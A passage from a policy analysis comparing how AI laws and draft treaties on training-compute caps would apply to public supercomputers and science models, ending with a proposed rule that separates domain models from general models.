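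It is unclear whether a national laboratory would have had to report under the rule on models. That rule named only "companies", but the contractors that run Argonne and Oak Ridge for the Energy Department are limited liability companies. The rule on hardware covered any organisation with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. No public machine now in use is that fast at 16 bits, but Solstice would be.

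Neither rule had an exception for research. Elsewhere in the order, Biden told the Energy Department to expand partnerships that use its computers to build foundation models for science and energy. He evidently saw no conflict between encouraging laboratories to train models and requiring reports on the largest ones, and there was none, because the rules required only reporting.

### A treaty draft with no research clause

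*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a treaty draft that goes much further. It proposes that every member country prohibit "the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, for example on information security and outside audits. LUMI could reach the lower threshold in about 12 minutes.

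The words "civilian or military" cover government laboratories as well as companies. The articles on obligations, thresholds and monitoring do not exempt research or scientific computing. Their definition of AI includes any system that learns from data and improves, so it would cover a large weather model as well as a chatbot. Countries would also have to report the locations of large concentrations of advanced chips, including their supercomputers.

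The draft treaty mentions research on powerful AI only in its article on a future international agency. The agency would enforce the treaty and study very powerful systems to learn how to control them. It could lift the prohibition if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The draft gives national laboratories no such role.

The ban on possession could affect scientists sooner than the ban on training. Argonne's service for its researchers includes the largest Llama 3.1, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The possession ban makes no exception for existing models, so Argonne would have to delete its copy, and anyone who had downloaded the larger Apertus would have to delete theirs.

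Miotti also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, although developers now train language models mostly with 16-bit numbers. Read literally, the definition would exclude most of the operations used to train BLOOM. If two 16-bit operations counted as one, the limit would allow twice as many 16-bit operations as the stated number. He may have meant to count every operation, but a treaty would need to settle this because some projects would be legal under one reading and illegal under another.

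### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the clearest research exclusion of these texts. Article 2(6) exempts AI models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research and development work on any model before its release, except testing in real-world conditions. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

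Scaling tests on a European machine are therefore outside the Act at any size, and so is a finished model that a laboratory keeps for its own experiments. The exclusion depends on the model's purpose and use, so universities have no general exemption, and a company's model is also excluded if it is built only for research. The Act can apply to public authorities, because its definition of a provider, the person or body responsible for a model, expressly includes them.

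The Act's research exemption ends when a laboratory makes a general model available for ordinary use. The Act covers models supplied free of charge as part of a commercial activity, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count uploading a model to a public repository for the first time as placing it on the market. A university might argue that publishing a model is not a commercial activity. Recital 109, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives this argument some support because it excuses people who develop models for scientific research from compliance and encourages them to comply voluntarily. But a developer who releases a general assistant for companies and public offices to build on would have trouble claiming that the model's sole purpose is research.

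The Act does not prohibit training at any amount of compute. The guidelines suggest that a model that generates text normally counts as general-purpose once its training compute reaches 10^23 FLOP. Its provider must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, which JUPITER could reach in about 16 days, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents.

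The guidelines also address inherited compute. Someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Poro 2's builders added about 1% to the compute Meta had used, and BLUUMI's added roughly a ninth to BLOOM's, so neither team would be fully responsible for the resulting model. Recital 111 includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, such as the text that Qwen models rewrote for EuroLLM-22B, but the compute used to train Qwen would not count.

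The Apertus team did not rely on the research exclusion. It designed its data rules to meet the Act and published a summary of the training data in the form the Act requires. Switzerland is not in the EU, but the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market. The team put its training compute at 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third below the systemic-risk threshold. Below that threshold, releasing a model under a free and open-source licence can remove the documentation duties but not those on copyright and the data summary, where the team put much of its effort. Compliance shaped the training text and probably lowered the model's quality somewhat, but it did not reduce the amount of compute the team could use.

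### American state laws

After Trump revoked the federal order, two states passed laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, have heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

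The law counts fine-tuning as part of a model's compute, but it covers a developer only if that developer has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A national laboratory that spends a few days of computing on tuning a company's frontier model would therefore not become a frontier developer. No public team so far would qualify either. Even Aurora, running nothing else at 30% utilisation, would need about four months to pass the threshold.

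The revenue test is poorly suited to public institutions. A small research institute would fall below it, but the University of California takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it from hospitals. If the university trained a model above the compute threshold and a court held that the law applies to it, that income could make it a large developer. A federal laboratory has a further defence, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. The same California law begins the planning process for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, so the state may eventually own a machine that can train models covered by the law.

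As passed by New York's legislature in June 2025, the RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It excluded accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were doing academic research. That exclusion would have exempted EPFL or Turku if they had been in New York, but it might not have exempted Argonne, which is a laboratory, not a college, or a partnership like the one between TurkuNLP and Silo AI. Later amendments replaced the spending test with a revenue test like California's, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

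### The treaty draft of 2025

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. It proposes a treaty led by the United States and China and explains the choices behind each article. Each country would promise not to train models above the treaty's limits and not to let anyone in its territory do so. Both promises would therefore cover government laboratories, which are part of the state and operate in its territory.

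The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires no approval for runs below 10^22. A country must report any run between these limits in advance, including all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the site and approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can demand checkpoints or order a pause. Under these rules, the Finnish team would have needed written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors to start training Poro in Kajaani.

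Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because it is below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous with current methods and leaves a margin in case methods improve. It is slightly less than the compute used to train models near the frontier in mid-2025. They call their numbers guesses that need more study. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead.

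Operations count at their 16-bit equivalent or their actual number, whichever is higher. This rule avoids the ambiguity in the 2023 draft and prevents a developer from lowering its count by switching to 8-bit numbers. It could be harder on scientists, who sometimes train domain models with 32-bit numbers for accuracy. If the conversion follows the number of bits, as the draft's measure of chip capacity does, each 32-bit operation would count as two.

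Models that exist when the treaty takes effect stay legal to use, unlike under the 2023 draft. Any further training of them counts as post-training, with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP per run. Poro 2's builders used 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP to add Finnish to the larger Llama 3.1. Training like this would be allowed with approval. The Swiss team could give the larger Apertus the reinforcement learning it lacked, if this took no more than about 1.6% of the original compute. The article has no rule for adding up successive runs, so a team could propose several on the same model, though inspectors could refuse to approve them.

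### Every supercomputer would be a monitored site

The draft would also require anyone who owns a connected set of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues calculate that a secret training run on 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The rule also covers chips used only for simulation if someone could use them for AI. Its list of examples includes three eight-chip servers in one building and "every supercomputer".

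A set of chips also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Three of LUMI's 2,978 GPU nodes together exceed this, though they are only about as fast as five H100s. Many university departments own enough hardware to fall under the rule.

Countries would have 120 days to gather and register these chips. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and get approval to move any chip or destroy a broken one. An appendix describes a timetable that starts with the largest sites. On that schedule, a country would register JUPITER and Aurora, each equal to well over 10,000 H100s, on the first day, but would not finish registering clusters of about 16 H100s until the second year, long after the 120-day deadline. According to the appendix, the authorities could also easily obtain records of academic purchases, so the register is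 clearly meant to include universities.

Large sites could stay where they are, under their current owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into a bigger centre, and their owners would use them remotely. Most users of public supercomputers already work remotely, so the change would affect a department with its own servers more than someone with an allocation on LUMI.

### What the draft allows for science

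No article exempts scientific computing, universities or national laboratories as such. Scientists would have to rely on several narrower provisions that apply to different parts of their work.

Ordinary simulation, such as a climate model that uses no machine learning, stays legal because the commentary on chip consolidation mentions "non-AI activities" as a permitted use of monitored data centres. Monitoring could still hinder this work. Inspectors may limit the speed of the connections between chips because training needs faster links than running a finished model does, but large simulations also need fast links. Inspectors may also restrict numerical precision to tell AI from other work. If they cannot verify what a machine is being used for, the operator must switch it off.

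The technical body may inspect sites by different methods, depending on how likely a machine is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues give the example of military or intelligence computers used for purposes unrelated to AI. The same reasoning would fit a weather service's supercomputer, but it fits Alps or Aurora poorly because both have trained language models. The provision changes only how machines are inspected and leaves the limits on training unchanged.

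Article VIII addresses science most explicitly. It restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine inspections, but not research on specific applications, including "scientific discovery", if that research does not advance general abilities. It permits and encourages work in fields such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. The compute limits in Article IV still apply to this work, so a team could freely develop a climate model but could not train it with more than 10^24 FLOP.

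Only a separate clause in Article IV can lift the limit. It lets the technical body grant "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. A carveout can allow supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP or make approval the default for smaller runs. Scientific research is not on the list, though it could qualify as another safe activity. The United States and China can each veto a carveout. Carveouts apply to activities, not institutions, so Oak Ridge could get permission for a protein model but not for a chatbot.

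General models built for science, such as Genesis-Science-1, fit none of these provisions neatly. Improving such a model would probably also improve its general abilities, which would put the work outside the allowance for applications.

The research rules could also restrict scientists who never train a large model. Article VIII restricts methods that would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed for advanced general systems. It is unclear whether this would cover the Apertus recipe, which uses 30 to 40% fewer tokens. The rules also restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips, which are defined to include GPUs. A laboratory could replace a worn-out supercomputer, but it might have to use chips no better than the old ones, because the rules make no exception for accelerators designed mainly for simulation.

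Another version of the text, *Article VIII* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no sentence permitting application research. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make the models more capable or more efficient to develop. If those methods include ways of dividing work among chips, as they do in the definitions of Scher and colleagues, the rule would cover much of what Oak Ridge and the AxoNN group published. Negotiators could therefore easily remove the allowance for science by changing the draft.

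Each country would also need an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. The commentary's American precedents for such an agency are the Energy Department and its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, which already control nuclear secrets. The Energy Department also runs the Genesis Mission and sponsors Genesis-Science-1. If the United States followed that precedent, the sponsor of a general model would police research on general models.

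### Higher limits on training, and limits on speed

Other proposals allow much more training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control, four of which specify thresholds. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24 FLOP, and a 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues prohibits training above 10^25. The other two require a licence from 10^25 and prohibit training only above 10^27. One of these, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025), sets a limit a thousand times higher than the one in the 2023 treaty draft.

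The other is Aguirre (2025), who argues in *Keep the Future Human* for stopping the development of AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. He favours "Tool AI", which may be very capable but lacks that combination, and he expects it to speed up scientific discovery. A protein model would clearly be a tool in this sense. Genesis-Science-1 is harder to classify, since it is general and will carry out long tasks, though people will approve its important decisions. Aguirre also calls for new forms of public and non-profit AI development, so he thinks public institutions could build such tools. His distinction depends on the system's properties, so a national laboratory would get no special treatment if it built AI that combined all three.

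The high training limits come with limits on processing speed, which could affect science more. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* sets a strict limit of 10^19 FLOP/s and requires a licence from 10^17, while Aguirre's figures are 10^20 and 10^18. If these apply to the 16-bit peak of a whole machine, JUPITER, Aurora, Frontier and Alps would all exceed the lower strict limit, and Lux would be almost exactly at it. Solstice would exceed both. Physicists might therefore lose a supercomputer under a plan that would have let the Swiss train Apertus without a licence.

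Aguirre's summary describes capping computation for training and operating AI, which suggests that the speed limit would cover only the AI running on a machine, not the machine itself. If so, a simulation could use the full machine while a language model could not, and someone would have to check which was running.

### Where the public models fall

The next table applies the EU Act and the two treaty drafts to the public models, as if their builders trained and released them now. The compute figures come from the standard formula, except in the last row, which gives the estimate for 90 days of JUPITER at 30% utilisation.

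| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | Treaty draft of 2023 | Treaty draft of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | below the guideline figure | regulated | monitored |
| Poro 34B | 2.1 × 10^23 | general-purpose | regulated | monitored |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10^23 | general-purpose | regulated | monitored |
| EuroLLM-22B | 5.4 × 10^23 | general-purpose | regulated | monitored |
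| Apertus 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | general-purpose | regulated | monitored |
| ALIA-40B | 2.3 × 10^24 | general-purpose | prohibited | prohibited |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | general-purpose | prohibited | prohibited |
| Poro 2 70B | 6.9 × 10^22 new, 6.4 × 10^24 in total | modified version of Meta's model | prohibited | monitored |
| 90 days of JUPITER | 5.5 × 10^25 | systemic risk | prohibited | prohibited |

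Poro 2 is the only model the two drafts treat differently. The 2023 draft limits the compute required to develop a system, which presumably includes what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The 2025 draft counts only the new training, because Llama 3.1 already exists. Genesis-Science-1 would be illegal to train under both drafts if it takes between 3 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the range estimated from its likely designs.

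The Al Ramiah prohibition and the licensing requirements in the other two proposals all begin at 10^25 FLOP. Every finished model in the table used less than that, so a limit at that level would have affected no public project so far. A limit of 10^24 would have stopped the two largest. The 90-day JUPITER run would violate the Al Ramiah prohibition and need a licence under the other two proposals.

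The scaling tests fall below all of these training thresholds. Oak Ridge's ten training steps on a trillion-parameter model used 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fifth of the lowest threshold. Under the 2025 draft, the team could run these tests without approval if the methods tested were not restricted, but the machine would be monitored.

### The calls and the accord of 2026

Calls to slow AI in 2026 mainly concerned companies. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. The first two steps do not apply to a national laboratory. The third could, but only if governments agreed to bind their own institutions. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a broader statement, which called for a prohibition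 on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The statement does not distinguish between public and private developers, but it also has no compute threshold and would not have affected a model like Apertus.

President Trump and six technology companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Its commitments apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026), but not to government laboratories.

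The companies that signed the accord promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord has no FLOP threshold and no research clause. Trump signed as president, but the commitments don't require the Energy Department to audit the models it trains or sponsors. Arcee did not sign, so Genesis-Science-1 is outside the accord unless the company chooses to follow it. When a signatory tunes its own model for a laboratory, the commitments cover the company's part of the work.

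On the same day, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows and asked for a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. That is probably why the Energy Department described its October awards for fusion and enzyme research as "Super Intelligence for science". The 2025 treaty draft would still not cover those projects, because it defines artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But American negotiators would have to discuss a ban on superintelligence while their government used almost the same name for software that designs enzymes.

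## Four ways to write a science exemption, tested on the models

Neither of the treaty drafts that prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP exempts public laboratories. Negotiators could add an exemption based on the institution that trains a model, the purpose of the training, the kind of model or the amount of compute.

To compare these options, suppose a treaty bans all training above 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the 2025 draft begins to require approval. Each of these invented clauses would exempt some training from the ban.

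| Basis | Clause |
|---|---|
| Institution | The prohibition does not apply to public universities and national laboratories. |
| Purpose | The prohibition does not apply to training for scientific research. |
| Kind of model | The prohibition does not apply to models trained only on data from one scientific field. |
| Amount | The prohibition does not apply to research projects that use at most 10^24 FLOP per model. |

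A good clause would let scientists continue work that has little to do with the danger the treaty is meant to address, without letting anyone train a general model of unlimited size. Rival governments could also agree on what it covers.

The next table applies the clauses to four general models and one domain model. The domain model is a hypothetical one that a university trains on protein sequences with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much compute as the brain researchers at Jülich could have used in five days. A university's weather model of the same size would get the same results.

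| Model | Institution | Purpose | Kind of model | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | disputed | disputed | not exempt | exempt |
| Apertus 70B | exempt | disputed | not exempt | not exempt |
| AuroraGPT-7B | exempt | exempt | not exempt | exempt |
| Genesis-Science-1 | not exempt | exempt | not exempt | probably not exempt |
| Protein model | exempt | exempt | exempt | exempt |

The clauses agree only about the protein model.

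### Institutions and their partners

A list of institutions is easy to apply because governments could attach it to the treaty, and nobody would have to examine a model to see whether it qualifies. It is harder to apply when a listed institution works with a company, as TurkuNLP did with Silo AI on Poro. If every developer must be public, Poro loses the exemption, although the team trained it on a public machine and answered a research question. If one public partner is enough, a company can avoid the cap by working with a university.

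Genesis-Science-1 would not qualify, because a company, Arcee AI, trains it. But the same people could legally train the same model if the Energy Department named a laboratory as the official developer and hired Arcee as its contractor.

Many companies could make a similar arrangement. Hansen's *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission* counts at least 24 technology companies that have agreed to help the mission, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The mission's consortium of companies, universities and other partners grew from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to around 70 in November, according to FedScoop. About 15 federal agencies have also joined the mission and committed more than $5 billion. Having so many partners could lead to long legal disputes over which of them trained a given model.

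The clause also does not exempt scientific work that companies do alone. In 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale reported training the largest version of its protein model ESM3 with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. ESM3 is a tool for biology, but a cap with this clause would forbid it while allowing a university to train a chatbot of any size.

### What "for science" describes

The purpose clause covers Genesis-Science-1 without a change to the contract. The Department of Energy describes the Genesis models as "designed specifically to accelerate scientific discovery" and expects scientists to use them for materials, fusion, biology and other fields. Hansen reports that Reflection AI, which has agreed to supply the laboratories with open models, calls its platform "purpose-built for scientific discovery".

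Both descriptions may be sincere. A general model helps scientists because it can read papers, write programs and plan a series of steps, and these abilities are just as useful outside science. Most companies that sell models to laboratories could therefore claim a scientific purpose without lying. The clause would favour developers who describe their purpose narrowly. Apertus's builders would have more trouble, because they also gave other reasons, such as legal compliance and serving Swiss users.

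A drafter could require science to be the sole purpose, as the EU's AI Act does. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) considers whether the Act's research exemption also covers AI that the Act bans. It argues for a narrow reading, because lawmakers put health, safety and fundamental rights ahead of innovation in writing the bans. Under that reading, researchers could perhaps examine a banned system but do little more. A compute cap is also a safety ban, so the same reasoning would favour a narrow reading of its research clause.

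With the word "sole", the clause would probably exclude Poro, Apertus and Genesis-Science-1, since each also serves a company or the general public. AuroraGPT could still qualify if Argonne kept it for research. But a cap on training has to apply before the training starts, and a purpose is partly a promise about how the model will be used afterwards. A laboratory could train a model only for research, and a year later a ministry could want to use the same weights.

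In their draft, Scher and colleagues avoid judging intentions by having the parties assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence, whatever its developer says. This is harsh on an honest scientist who miscounts their compute, but it prevents a government from defending a secret project as research.

### Science models that also learn from general text

The clause based on the kind of model separates the cases best. It exempts the protein model, whoever trains it, but none of the general models. It also fits the approach of Scher and colleagues, who want to stop more capable general models while allowing narrow ones.

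However, it excludes models that many scientists want. AuroraGPT's builders planned to combine scientific papers with general text, because a model trained only on papers would be a poor assistant. Scientific papers are also written in ordinary language and cover many subjects. Arcee AI says Genesis-Science-1 will also learn to work with Python, Fortran and C++, and with CUDA and HIP, the systems for programming Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators. Scientists need these skills to modernise simulations, and engineers need many of them to train AI models.

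Allowing a small share of general text would not solve the problem. Even one per cent of a 15-trillion-token run, like the one for Apertus, is 150 billion tokens, half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Some projects are also hard to classify from their descriptions. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists MAESTRO, a "multi-agent AI expert" for managing underground reservoirs of geothermal heat. Its subject is narrow, but a system of agents that reason about geology may well run on a general language model. The department expects teams to turn Genesis-Science-1 into laboratory assistants and simulation surrogates. Such a surrogate would do the work of a domain model, even though it was made from a general one.

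Better records would help. The Department of Energy keeps its models and agents in a searchable repository, with cards that describe each model, agent and dataset. An authority could require a card like this before a training run and compare it with the data actually used. It could also test checkpoints to see whether a supposed protein model had learned to answer questions in English.

A narrow model can still be dangerous, which is why the 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold for biological models. An exemption from a cap on general AI should therefore leave separate rules on biological models in force.

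### A ceiling that forbids existing models

A compute limit avoids arguments about partners and purposes. But a limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid ALIA-40B and the larger Apertus model, both of which anyone can already download. It would also forbid ESM3, which exceeds the limit by a few per cent but is not the kind of AI the treaty's supporters fear most.

A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would allow every finished public model so far and still limit what Jülich could do with JUPITER. But if the treaty's members consider 10^25 FLOP safe for a university, they have little reason to forbid a company from training the same model, and a ceiling high enough for research would become the cap for everyone.

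Any fixed ceiling also becomes more permissive as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that takes 9 × 10^24 today, which is more than the larger Apertus took. For this reason, Miotti proposes annual reviews and expects the limits to come down. A team planning a five-year project could not rely on the limit that applied when it started. The research restrictions in the 2025 draft are meant to slow these improvements in methods.

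### Chips bought for simulation

All four clauses concern training. A treaty may also limit how many accelerators anyone can own, and climate scientists would need an exemption from that limit even if they never trained a model. But a laboratory that buys a machine like JUPITER for climate research could also use it to train a large general model, whichever accelerators it chooses.

Scher and colleagues see two ways to prevent large-scale training: ensure that nobody has the necessary hardware, or ensure that nobody uses it for that purpose. An exemption from chip limits gives up the first method for some of the world's largest machines and relies entirely on the second. It therefore needs a rule on use, such as:

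"Owners of accelerators acquired under this exemption may not use them, or let others use them, to train a general model above the limit that applies to everyone."

The words "let others use them" matter because laboratories share and sometimes sell their computing time, as Oak Ridge does on Lux. The rule also has to keep applying to the chips if the laboratory sells them. When Discovery replaces Frontier, for example, Oak Ridge will have about 38,000 accelerators that are too slow for its scientists but could still train a large model.

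A rule on use cannot stop a government from leaving the treaty and keeping the machines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with many chips could break out quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. They accept this risk to keep the benefits of existing AI. To contain it, their draft allows limits on annual chip production that leave enough to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses. Scientific supercomputers would have to fit within those limits, or a country could stockpile chips by classifying new data centres as climate laboratories.

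The START I arms control treaty of 1991 offers a partial parallel. Space rockets and long-range missiles use much of the same technology, and the treaty forbade the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites. Scher and colleagues cite this rule as a precedent for keeping AI chips apart from other computers. A rule like this cannot separate AI from science on a machine like Alps, where the same chips are used for both.

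### The case for exempting science

Most of the arguments about exempting public laboratories from a training cap come from positions the people cited here have taken on related questions. None of them has argued for or against an exemption directly.

The strongest argument for an exemption is that a cap without one would do real harm to people who are not causing the danger. Researchers use accelerators to forecast storms, design fusion devices and study diseases, and taking away their machines would hardly reduce the risk from superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept much of this and hope that their restrictions on AI research can have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". The argument is convincing for simulation and domain models, but it does not show that a laboratory should be free to train a general model.

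Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, expects AI systems to take part in the whole research process, from forming a hypothesis to analysing the results. Broadband Breakfast reports that he knows many people in the AI community worry about rapid scaling, and that he thinks successes in fusion or quantum computing will win them over. He was not talking about a compute cap. Success in fusion would show that the systems are useful, which many of the worried people already believe, but it would not address their concern that more capable general models could be dangerous.

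Gil's vision does reveal a harm that exempting domain models would not prevent. If agents based on general models become a normal part of research, a cap on general models will slow science even though every simulation remains legal. Under the 2025 draft, laboratories could keep using existing models but would have to do without better ones. Supporters of a cap have to accept that loss.

The best argument for exempting general models is that the public needs alternatives to companies' models. Companies have already trained models far above 10^24 FLOP, and the 2025 draft would let them keep using those models. A public laboratory that started later could not legally catch up. The cap would preserve a few companies' lead, and researchers would depend on models whose training they cannot examine.

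Scher and colleagues share the worry about private power. They warn that if superintelligence arrives on the current path, as few as one to ten people might control it. But they want to stop everyone from building it, while an exemption would make public laboratories the only places that could legally build larger models. Companies would then have a strong reason to partner with them. Public institutions can also meet many needs with models below a common ceiling or by tuning existing open-weight models. The argument for public alternatives therefore supports a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, which would have allowed Apertus, better than it supports having no ceiling.

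### The case against

An exemption could let a government continue a forbidden project under another name. The Energy Department sponsors Genesis-Science-1 and also oversees American nuclear weapons. Its fact sheet on models lists both national security and scientific discovery among the aims, and FedScoop notes that people have compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Chinese negotiators could reasonably wonder what an exempt American laboratory was training, and American negotiators would have the same doubts about a Chinese one.

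Continued inspections of the laboratory would do little to justify an exemption that removes every limit on training, because inspectors would have little to check. They could confirm that the machine belongs to a scientific institution and that it is training a huge general model, but both would be legal.

Even an honest project would be hard to trust. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they list secret state-backed projects among the main threats to their agreement. They allow gentler inspection of sensitive sites but admit that unequal methods could weaken support for the agreement if countries find them unfair. An exemption from the training limit would be much more unequal, since it would most benefit the countries with the largest public supercomputers. A country without such a machine might reasonably ask why its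 companies must stop while another country's laboratories continue.

Open weights create a further problem, because publishing is a normal part of science. If an exempt laboratory released its model, people everywhere, including in countries outside the treaty, could use the result of training that the cap would otherwise forbid. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using models that developers have already released.

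The treaty could require the laboratory to keep the weights secret. That would limit their spread, but it would also remove public models' main scientific advantage over companies' models, which is that outsiders can study them. A closed general model under government control would also look even more like a disguised state project. Most domain models do not pose this dilemma, because they are useful to scientists when published and can do little else.

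### The chemical precedent

The closest precedent for a science exemption is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. It bans chemical weapons but lets factories, farms and hospitals use many toxic substances, if the purpose is permitted and the use stays within limits that an inspector can check.

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", in the text published by PacLII, a legal database for the Pacific islands. The permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxic effects, according to the OPCW, which oversees the convention.

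The definition also mentions types and quantities. *Fundamental Provisions*, published by India's authority for the convention (NACWC), says this objective test protects against abuse of the test of intent. A government can claim that a tonne of nerve agent is for medical research, but the quantity makes the claim absurd.

The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1 substances, which include nerve agents such as sarin. The UK government's *opcw inspection guidance 2016* (2016) describes them as chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no permitted use. A country may have at most one tonne of them in total. The table shows the rules for making them for research, medicine or pharmacy.

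| Amount made per year | Permitted place | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 100 grams per site | ordinary laboratory | no declaration or inspection |
| 100 grams to 10 kilograms per site | facility that the government approves | declaration and inspection |
| Larger amounts, within the one-tonne limit | the country's single small-scale facility | declaration, inspection and limits on equipment |

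The equipment limits prevent a country from quickly turning its small facility into a weapons factory. According to NACWC, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously.

The convention also covers ordinary chemical plants. The UK government explains that sites making many common organic chemicals may have to be declared and inspected because their equipment is versatile. A public supercomputer is more like such a plant than a nerve-agent laboratory, since most of its work is harmless but it could quickly be switched to other work.

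Several of these ideas would work in a compute cap. A claim of scientific purpose should never be enough without a limit on amount or type. The cap can exempt small laboratories, much as the 2025 draft requires no approval below 10^22 FLOP. Versatile facilities should be open to inspection even when their owners have done nothing suspicious, and the rules should apply to both governments and companies.

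Limits on equipment don't carry over well to computing. A chemist can do useful research with a few grams, but a climate scientist may need thousands of accelerators. A treaty that relied only on hardware limits to keep a laboratory below 10^24 FLOP a year could allow it only about 107 H100s, assuming 30% utilisation. JUPITER has more than two hundred times as many chips.

A small exemption is also riskier for models than for chemicals. People can copy a model without limit, which they can't do with a hundred grams of sarin. The compute needed for a given ability falls each year, unlike the lethal dose of a nerve agent. Chemists know which substances belong on Schedule 1, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a general model will be able to do.

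Both treaty drafts borrow from the convention. Miotti names it as one of the models for his draft but includes no list of permitted purposes. Scher and colleagues cite it for facility declarations, transfer bans and short-notice inspections. Their draft comes closer to the convention's permitted purposes by allowing applied research, and it still limits training for that research, somewhat as the convention limits quantities.

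### A combined rule

The most workable parts of the four clauses and the chemical precedent fit together in one rule:

"Owners must declare every machine above a set size. Anyone may use a declared machine to run simulations and train domain models, but nobody may train a general model above the common ceiling."

The rule needs a strict definition of a domain model, based on the form of its training data rather than the name of its field. The definition could allow measurements, images from instruments, simulation results and biological sequences, with short labels where needed. It would exclude ordinary language and computer code, so a language model trained on physics papers would count as general. If code were allowed, a developer could call programming a scientific field and train a model with unlimited compute to write software, including software for building more AI.

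The table applies the rule with two possible ceilings. It assumes that Genesis-Science-1 will be a sparse model, with its likely size estimated from Arcee's earlier work.

| Model | Ceiling of 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | allowed | allowed |
| Apertus 70B | forbidden | allowed |
| AuroraGPT-7B | allowed | allowed |
| Genesis-Science-1 | probably forbidden | probably allowed |
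| Protein model | allowed at any size | allowed at any size |

This rule treats a general model the same way whoever trains it, which resolves the disputed cases. Silo AI's part in Poro no longer matters, and neither does the scientific purpose of Genesis-Science-1. The rule also covers the supply of chips. A laboratory could own a large machine for simulation, but it would have to declare the machine and keep its general models below the ceiling.

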